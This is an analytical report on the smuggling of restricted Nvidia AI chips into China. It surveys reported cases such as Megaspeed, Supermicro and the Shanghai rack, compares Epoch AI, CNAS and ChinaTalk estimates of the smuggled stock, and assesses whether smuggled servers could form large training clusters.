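
Megaspeed International, the largest company under suspicion, has not been charged with anything. It is a neocloud in Singapore, a company whose main business is renting out accelerators. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026), Alice Huang founded it in 2023, Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware up to 2025 at $4.6 billion.

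The reported number of chips is at least 136,000, of which Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000. The larger number is consistent with the $4.6 billion involved, which would buy about 130,000 chips at the price Lui paid. If the roughly 50,000 chips Nvidia had not catalogued were H100s, they could train Llama 3.1 405B twice in 54 days.

This gap is a reason to suspect that Megaspeed sent the missing chips to China, but it isn't proof. Nvidia may not have inspected every site, and some chips may have been in storage or in transit when it counted. Much of what Megaspeed bought also had a lawful use. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the company rented much of its hardware to Alibaba, and chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia never enter China.

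US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal part of the investigation. By the time the Commerce Department acted publicly, on 23 November 2026, Nvidia had not sold to Megaspeed for more than a year.

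On that day BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, which bars sellers from supplying listed companies with US-controlled goods without a licence. BIS acted because of a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to the filing quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A listing on those grounds requires much less evidence than a conviction. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

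Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company has also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A credible audit could largely settle whether the chips were diverted to China by showing whether they are still in Malaysia.

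The case extended to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with Alice Huang. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client, and Nvidia said it had recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

According to Outlook India, an investigation by the technology publication The Information also linked Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, to a much larger alleged diversion. The Information alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s with some A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters said it could not verify the allegations.

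The numbers come to about $31,000 a chip, close to what Lui paid, so they are at least consistent with each other. But 240,000 chips is far more than any court case has involved, and far more than the 136,000 that Megaspeed reportedly imported. Even if Megaspeed had sent all its chips to China, the network would have needed other large importers. The Information also described Chinese customers using chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, and any of the 240,000 used that way would be rented. If the figure is right and all the chips entered China, they would exceed the 186,000 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of Grok 4's size.

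### Servers traced or stopped in Asia

Serial numbers linked one smuggled machine to its first buyer. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte then checked the serial numbers of a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300-type chips. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, they matched a sample unit that Gigabyte had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, and Gigabyte later made smaller deliveries to the same customer.

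Gigabyte said that it had the required export permits and the customer's written promise not to divert the rack, and that it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. It did not name the customer and, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), declined to say whether Megaspeed had been one of its customers. The match is strong evidence for this one rack, because Gigabyte confirmed it against its own interest.

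The evidence on the rest of the site is less certain. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had pledged up to $270 million of AI computing equipment as collateral for financing. Much of the equipment was registered at the same facility. At Lui's price, $270 million would buy about 7,700 chips, but the records cover computing equipment in general, and some of it may not be restricted.

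On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.1 million, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Officials linked them to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted shipments, including 72 servers seized in June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total value of the linked seizures at $25 million. Officials said only that the October shipment was bound for another Asian country, so China is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

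Singapore police have charged four people and four companies with fraud, accusing them of falsely telling suppliers, including Dell and Supermicro, that firms in Singapore would be the end users of servers. Tom's Hardware reports that one executive's charge covers 917 servers, which may contain Nvidia accelerators. If each server held eight, that would be about 7,300 chips.

The charge in Singapore is fraud because the country does not enforce unilateral US export controls. Malaysia's government has also admitted that it has no specific law against re-exporting chips, according to The Rakyat Post. Once a server lands in either country, it is therefore beyond the reach of US law enforcement, and prosecutors mostly learn of its onward shipment later, from bank records, emails and serial numbers.

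### Lots, models and buyers

C4ADS searched public records for smuggled chips and found tiny but well-documented amounts. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one H100 server.

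C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the real flow, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its sample also leans towards small buyers, since universities have to publish their purchases and private companies do not, even if they have ten thousand smuggled chips.

The chip counts in the table are based on eight chips per server for lots stated in servers, and on Lui's price of $35,000 a chip for lots stated in dollars. For the Supermicro lots, the lower count uses the $50,000 a chip implied by Malaysia's October seizure.

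| Lot | As stated | Approximate chips | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University purchases | 56 chips | 56 | Documented in Chinese records |
| Shanghai rack | One rack | 72 | Serial numbers matched by maker |
| Lui's Kuala Lumpur order | 27 servers | 216 | Charged |
| Malaysian seizure, October 2026 | 30 servers | 240 | Seized; destination undisclosed |
| C4ADS's 50 shipments | $13.4 million | 380 | Documented in trade data |
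| Florida shipments | 400 A100s | 400 | Charged |
| Singapore servers | 917 servers | 7,300 | Charged as fraud |
| Lui, all shipments | Over $300 million | 8,500 | Charged |
| Supermicro, April–May 2025 | $510 million | 10,000–14,500 | Charged; one guilty plea |
| Supermicro, all sales to Company-1 | $2.5 billion | 50,000–71,000 | Amount sent to China unproven |
| Megaspeed, all imports | $4.6 billion | 136,000 | Reported; diversion denied |
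| The Information's network | $7.5 billion | 240,000 | Reported; unverified |

The diverted lots vary in size by a factor of several thousand, and the evidence is weaker for the larger ones. The best-documented lots would fit in a few racks. The largest lot that prosecutors expressly say reached China, $510 million worth of hardware from Supermicro, is big enough for a serious training cluster if one customer received all of it.

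The chip models reaching China have kept up with Nvidia's range. Lui allegedly shipped A100s and H100s in 2023 and 2024, the Supermicro servers of spring 2025 included H200s and B200s, and the Shanghai rack holds B300-type chips that Gigabyte delivered in late 2025. Controls on a new model have delayed its arrival in China, at least in small numbers, by months rather than years.

Much less is known about the Chinese buyers. In announcing the Supermicro charges, the U.S. Attorney's Office refers to multiple customers and delivery locations but names none of them. The buyers C4ADS identified are universities and research institutions, most with ties to the government and the defence industry, and the Shanghai chips belonged to two companies. Reuters found in April 2024 that several Chinese organisations had obtained restricted chips from local resellers, in servers made by Supermicro, Dell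 and Gigabyte, though it could not tell whether the resellers had bought them before the rules tightened. This evidence suggests a market with many buyers, most of whom buy a few servers at a time. The Supermicro brokers' unnamed customers could still include a large buyer, and the $510 million lot is the most likely place to find one.

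## How many chips have been smuggled

Prosecutors and reporters find only some of the smuggling, so the sum of their cases is probably too low, though unproven cases could make it too high. The most detailed attempt to correct for both problems is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

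Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and by counting chips resold in China. The two counts should give about the same total, because a smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and reach someone in China, who usually buys it from a dealer. For each count, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for every uncertain quantity from a range the researchers find plausible and works out the total. The spread of the totals gives the interval, which is only as good as the chosen ranges.

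### Chips leaving the supply chain

The count of smuggled chips starts from twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers into 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. That implies a price of about $31,000 a chip, which is low for that mix, so its estimate for Supermicro may be somewhat high.

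The simulation then makes three corrections:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI estimates that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, because the indictment alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia had not found, anywhere from none to all may have reached China. The reports are about 80 percent accurate. The median estimate is that about 25 percent of all smuggling has come to light.

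The midpoints of these ranges are 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the other ten cases. Reducing their sum by a fifth leaves about 153,000. The table shows this total, with and without Megaspeed, divided by each of three detection rates.

| Detection rate | Smuggled (H100e) | Without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 430,000 |
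| 80% | 190,000 | 140,000 |

Epoch AI estimates the diversion count at a median of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is a little below the table's 610,000, but the interval almost matches the table's results for detection rates of 80 and 10 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty in the diversion count therefore comes from the detection rate.

The report's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for that rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent, with nearly the same median. The difference affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate, which would be about 255,000 H100e at 60 percent instead of 190,000 at 80 percent.

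The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch AI compared chip smuggling with other hidden offences, using tax evasion (about 25 percent detected) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent) as reference points. It chose a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That argument is sensible but doesn't narrow the range much, and Epoch AI says the evidence cannot settle whether the true rate is closer to 10 or 80 percent.

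A detection rate of 25 percent implies that about 460,000 H100e went unnoticed. That would take more than four other schemes the size of the Supermicro one, or a very large number of small ones. Large schemes are probably easier to notice because they need large orders from a few server makers, which is a reason to suspect the true rate is above 25 percent.

If The Information's later allegation of 240,000 diverted chips is true, however, a detection rate of 80 percent is very unlikely. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought. Even if the 240,000 include all 50,000 of the chips that Nvidia had not found, they add about 190,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, to Epoch AI's list. Assuming no overlap with other cases and no shipments after 2025, the April 2026 list would have covered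 at most about 60 percent of the smuggling alleged by November.

The Megaspeed entry has become less certain since April. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. But Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the last column of the table is more accurate.

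### Chips for sale in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise them and reporters can call the dealers. Epoch AI draws on several such investigations. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, many of whom had dozens of chips. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, when Chinese buyers could not get the H20.

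The resale count is the number of dealers times the number of chips each sells in a year, divided by the share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers, which has a median of 82 percent. For 2024, Epoch AI uses ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The middle values, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips sold through dealers, or about 145,000 smuggled chips in total.

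The range of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer is so wide that the middle value is a poor guide to the average. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few dealers sell far more than the rest, the average dealer sells about 2,700 chips and the total rises to about 250,000. The total therefore depends heavily on a handful of the largest dealers. Epoch AI also assumes that good and bad years affect all dealers together. If it had drawn each dealer's sales independently, the highs and lows would have cancelled out and the range for the total would have been too narrow.

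The inputs for 2025 are weaker still, because fewer reporters counted dealers that year. Epoch AI widens its range to between 20 and 200 dealers and allows for much larger ones during the H20 ban. It bases these on Gate of the Era, which sold almost $400 million of chips in those months, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of roughly $42,000 a chip, so Gate of the Era would have sold about 9,600 chips in a quarter. That is a yearly rate of 38,000, just under Epoch AI's upper limit of 40,000 for a dealer in this period.

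The resale count has a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Unlike the diversion count, it may count a server twice if one dealer sells it to another before it reaches a user. It also relies on dealers' statements about their stock, which they have a reason to exaggerate to a caller who might be a customer.

### Combining the two counts

Epoch AI averages the two simulations draw by draw and gives the diversion count more weight because indictments state specific quantities. But the combined median is 660,000, closer to the resale count. Both counts have a long upper tail, so one very high draw raises the average more than one low draw can reduce it, which pushes the median up. Lognormal curves fitted to the two published ranges give a median of about 660,000, assuming weights of 60 to 40.

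Averaging also narrows the interval, since errors in one count partly cancel errors in the other. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, but the two counts share much of their evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the chips in the Financial Times report may be the same Supermicro servers that appear in the indictment. Because both counts estimate the same number, we can instead treat them as competing estimates, with a 60 percent chance that the diversion count is the right one. The same curves then give a median of about 590,000 and an interval of 190,000 to 1.9 million. This wider interval better reflects the uncertainty about the total.

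### Other estimates of the total

In an earlier estimate at CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria continued the series for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The table compares their medians with Epoch AI's.

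| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Through 2025, H100e | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2024 chips were H100s and H200s, while CNAS assumed more A100s. Epoch AI also assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers choose the best chips. With CNAS's mix of chips, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips grows by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but its estimate in H100e triples because the 2025 chips were faster.

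The medians are close together, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its number of dealers and most of its figures for sales per dealer from the same estimate. Single cases can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public.

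### Customs records and electricity

Customs records can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on dealers or detection rates. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

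Smuggling would produce such a gap, because a smuggler has a reason to hide servers from Malaysian customs, while the importer in China can declare them as servers without breaking Chinese law. Outlook India reports that the 30 servers seized in October 2026 had allegedly been declared as electronic components.

The gap may also have causes other than smuggling. Customs offices generally record imports by country of origin and exports by destination. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore can therefore appear as an import from Malaysia in Chinese records and as an export to Singapore in Malaysian records. Many servers also contain no AI chips.

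If smuggled AI servers account for the whole $3.2 billion, they contained 64,000 to 91,000 chips at $35,000 to $50,000 each, or between a seventh and a fifth of the roughly 450,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for the two years. Adding all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion, assuming none of it passed through Malaysia, gives 114,000 to 163,000 chips. At Epoch AI's average of about 1.5 H100e per chip, that is 170,000 to 240,000 H100e, still below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The rest of the estimated chips would have had to go through other countries or enter China under a false description. Both are possible, but the median of 660,000 H100e requires at least as much smuggling outside the Malaysia and Supermicro channels as through them.

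The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure. According to its data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At 1,450 watts for each H100 or 2,090 for each B200, this is about 1 million H100s or 720,000 B200s, and the B200s would be equivalent to about 1.8 million H100e. The figure dates from December 2026, so it may include nearly a year more of smuggling than Epoch AI's. It may also include chips that were legal when China bought them, such as the H800, which would account for about 170 megawatts.

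### Smuggling in 2026

Estimates for 2026 are rougher. Early in the year, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire chips equivalent to about 320,000 B300s, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected lawful H200s to make up about 60 percent and Huawei's chips about 25 percent. The remaining 15 percent would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that proxies had ordered illegally from factories outside China. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that 15 percent comes to about 120,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling in 2025.

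The forecast assumed that H200s would supply 60 percent of the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, or about 480,000 H200s. Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. Smugglers gained most in 2025 when the H20 was unavailable, so the shortage of lawful chips in 2026 probably kept demand for smuggled ones high. But the arrests and seizures of 2026 broke up some of the largest known smuggling channels. The 120,000 figure is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

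### Lawful imports, Huawei and smuggling compared

The next table shows how much computing power China had from each source around the end of 2025. The figures come from ChinaTalk, except for the second estimate of smuggled chips, which is Epoch AI's.

| Source | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Huawei | 700,000 | 560,000–1.1 million, with the next row |
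| Other Chinese chipmakers | 204,000 | See Huawei |
| Smuggled, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Using its own estimate of smuggling, ChinaTalk's total is about 2.8 million H100e. The chips physically in China come to 1.8 million, or about 2 million using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Smuggled chips are therefore between a quarter and a third of the stock in China. Epoch AI also finds from customs and production data that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. Chip designers have sold roughly 20 million H100e worldwide, and 10 percent of that is 2 million, which roughly matches the stock in the table.

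A separate ChinaTalk article also reaches 2.8 million, starting from demand. It calculates that China's models need at least 558,000 H100e and assumes that Chinese companies use 20 percent of their whole fleet at any time. The agreement is limited support for the figure because the result depends heavily on that assumption. Using 30 percent gives 1.9 million, and using 15 percent gives 3.7 million.

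The amount of computing power China rents is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, lowers the estimated rented share of China's computing power from more than a third to about a fifth.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, measured by rated speed, because Nvidia's official exports paused. Over the whole period, however, Nvidia chips account for more computing power than Huawei's 700,000 H100e, since lawful sales of about 440,000 H100e and Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e add up to 1.1 million. Huawei's rated speed may also overstate what its chips do in practice. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia does worldwide in 2026, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth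 memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

Smuggled chips make up an even larger share of the computing power suited to pretraining than of the total. Nearly half of lawful imports are H20s (about 224,000 H100e), which are better suited to inference than to pretraining. The lawful A100s, A800s and H800s total about 217,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought in about three times as much training-grade Nvidia computing power as Chinese companies have ever bought lawfully.

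### What the smuggled chips could train

A training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) needs 186,000 H100s for 90 days. If one developer owned every smuggled chip and could connect them all, it could do the following.

| Smuggled stock (H100e) | Runs of 5 × 10²⁶ at the same time | Time for one run of 5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.6 | 19 months |
| 660,000 | 3.5 | 8 months |
| 1.6 million | 8.6 | 3.5 months |

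Even at the low estimate, there would be enough smuggled chips for one training run of Grok 4's size, and at the median there would be enough for about fourteen such runs a year. At the median, a run ten times as large would take about eight months, slightly less than the nine-month practical limit.

These are upper bounds because the chips belong to many buyers. They also assume that a mixture of A100s, H100s and B200s from different shipments would run as efficiently as Meta's cluster of identical H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, smugglers had brought in about 159,000 H100e by the end of 2024, too few for a 90-day run of Grok 4's size even if one company had owned them all.

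The largest obstacle to assembling 186,000 H100s is the small size of the typical sale. A developer that bought 300 chips at a time, like the customers of the dealer in the New York Times report, would need to make 620 purchases.

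## Whether smuggled servers can form a large training cluster

A developer that made those 620 purchases would own about 23,000 servers from hundreds of separate shipments. To form a cluster, it would also need the servers to match, a fast network, a building that can power and cool them, and engineers who can keep them running without Nvidia's help. A capable Chinese laboratory can get past most of these obstacles. It is harder to find enough servers and one owner willing to pay for them.

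### Building with mixed hardware

Each step of pretraining finishes only when the slowest chip does. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s has a total capacity of about 3,500 H100e. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, however, the cluster trains at the speed of 2,000 H100s. The buyer could give the B200s larger shares, which complicates the software, or keep the B200s for pretraining and use the H100s for experiments and inference. H100s and H200s mix easily because their arithmetic and links are equally fast. Smuggled chips range from A100s to B300s, so the largest uniform cluster a buyer could build is much smaller than the total stock.

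Buyers also need complete eight-GPU servers. An H100 in such a server can send 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, while a loose card in an ordinary expansion slot can send about 64. Each of Meta's chips could send its partial results in half a second, but sending them through the slot would take nearly four seconds, and the whole training step lasted only six. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, but such cards are a poor substitute for these servers in a large pretraining run.

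Smugglers mostly move whole servers rather than loose cards. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes a preference for eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport and maintain. A rack of 72 chips can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack in Shanghai contradicts his claim in at least one case.

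The network between servers is easier to obtain than the chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs hundreds of switches and tens of thousands of cables, but they don't have to come from Nvidia. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B over Ethernet, the common standard for data-centre networks. Chinese companies make Ethernet switches and many of the world's optical modules.

Electricity is not a serious obstacle either. At about 2,000 watts a chip, 10,000 B300s need roughly 20 megawatts before cooling, and Huawei's site at Horinger already draws 170 megawatts. Air can cool eight-GPU servers, but a 72-chip rack draws about 150 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which many older buildings lack.

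### Repairs without Nvidia

Nvidia warns that diverted systems fail because it neither services nor repairs them. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 430 interruptions in 90 days. A pessimistic assumption is that half of them would permanently break a chip. If nobody could repair anything, each broken chip would take its server out of the run, and the cluster would lose about 17 percent of its 1,250 servers. If technicians could move working chips between damaged servers, it would lose only about 2 percent of its chips.

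To keep smuggled servers running, a buyer needs a competent workshop and a stock of spares, but not necessarily Nvidia's help. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* points out that the volume of sales suggests Chinese buyers have found support somewhere. The sales are weaker evidence of support for large clusters than for single servers, because a company that uses its servers for inference can leave a broken one switched off.

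Firmware, the software built into the chips and servers, could become a bigger problem. The Decoder reports that Nvidia is developing a feature to track the location of Blackwell chips. If Nvidia required the feature and made it hard to remove, a large smuggled cluster would be difficult to hide. Chips already in China are less exposed to tracking because their owners can refuse updates.

### Typical orders and the clusters they could fill

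Most known orders are far smaller than a frontier cluster. The largest that reporters have described went through brokers. One who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese electrical-appliance company, and another, Mike, handled 4,800 chips. The table shows how many orders of each size a developer would need for a training run the size of GPT-4's in 90 days (7,400 H100s) or Grok 4's in nine months (62,000), assuming that every chip is an H100.

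| Order | Chips | Orders for GPT-4's size | Orders for Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of one dealer's usual orders | 300 | 25 | 207 |
| Large order described by another dealer | 2,000 | 4 | 31 |
| William's order | 2,400 | 4 | 26 |
| Chips handled by Mike | 4,800 | 2 | 13 |

A few large orders would be enough to build a cluster the size of the one that trained GPT-4. Matching Grok 4's cluster would take more than a dozen orders as large as Mike's, and large orders attract attention. William's order was so big that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to check that the customer had properly installed the equipment. Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted, so the inspection evidently did not stop the deal.

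The busiest known dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of hardware during the H20 ban of 2025. Its B200 servers cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) each, according to Tom's Hardware. At those prices, its sales would amount to 800 to 950 servers, or about 6,500 to 7,600 chips, fewer than the 9,600 estimated from Epoch AI's average price. The chips could have formed a large cluster if one customer had bought them all, but the number of customers is unknown.

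### What a 10,000-chip cluster would cost

In October 2026 a B300 "rack" sold for about $2.8 million in China and $600,000 elsewhere, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The rack almost certainly held eight chips, which makes the Chinese price $350,000 a chip. If it had held 72, the foreign price would have been about $8,300 a chip, but an eight-GPU B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States in April, or $69,000 a chip, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The Financial Times had also used "rack" for eight B200s in 2025. In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gave a price of up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price.

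A cluster of 10,000 B300s needs 1,250 servers, which would cost $3.5 billion at the Chinese street price and $750 million at the price abroad. The markup depends partly on the foreign price used. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million per server, which would put the foreign cost of the cluster at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

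The same cluster was much cheaper a year earlier.

| Date | Eight-GPU B300 server in China | 1,250 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.57 million) | $0.7 billion |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $1.25 billion |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $1.4 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $3.5 billion |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $3.75 billion |

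The first two prices come from a Reuters report carried by The Standard, and the third from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The December price comes from 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Reuters' sources attributed much of the spring price rise to the prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder in March.

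These totals leave out the network, spares and building, and they assume that a buyer could get 1,250 servers at the same unit price as a single server. By December that assumption was doubtful. A Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been out of stock, leaving H200s, H100s and even A100s as the alternatives.

For training, 10,000 B300s are equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. They could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in 27 days, but one the size of Grok 4's would take 22 months, far beyond the practical limit. To finish it in nine months, a developer would need about 3,100 servers, which would cost $8.7 billion at October's price.

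### The planned data centres in western China

The clearest sign that someone in China wanted to concentrate restricted chips came from Bloomberg in July 2025. Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, which together were to hold more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that about 80,500 of these chips were meant for one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. A cluster of that size could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about seven months.

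Planning was much further along than chip supply. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that by June 2025 at least seven projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. The only company it names is Nyocor, a Tianjin energy firm that planned 625 servers. The Decoder reports that the first phase was to have 250 H100 servers, about 2,000 chips, for lease to Infinigence AI. The project documents give no source for the chips.

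Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. It also found no evidence that smaller numbers had gone to centralised sites, according to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. People familiar with the US investigations said they knew of no smuggling network able to collect more than 100,000 chips and send them to one place.

US officials thought only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were in China at the time. That looks too low, since Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2024 is the equivalent of 159,000 H100s. Even by Epoch's estimate, the 39 projects would have needed almost three-quarters of everything smuggled by then.

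Nvidia told Bloomberg that a company asking online for restricted GPUs has not built a data centre. This is a reasonable objection to treating the 115,000 GPUs as more than a wish. But the approvals show that local governments were willing to back sites designed around chips that nobody could lawfully sell them.

### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

The strongest claim of an actual smuggled cluster concerns DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory that disclosed training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Intermediaries allegedly installed the servers in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, then took them apart and imported the pieces into China. According to The Decoder, dealers allegedly reassembled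 the servers at Chinese facilities.

Nvidia answered that it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them. In the same statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Reports of an Elaborate Chinese GPU Smuggling Operation Are Far-Fetched*, the company also said, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive". In this statement, Nvidia denied knowing of one smuggling method but did not deny that DeepSeek had the chips.

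In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips. According to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

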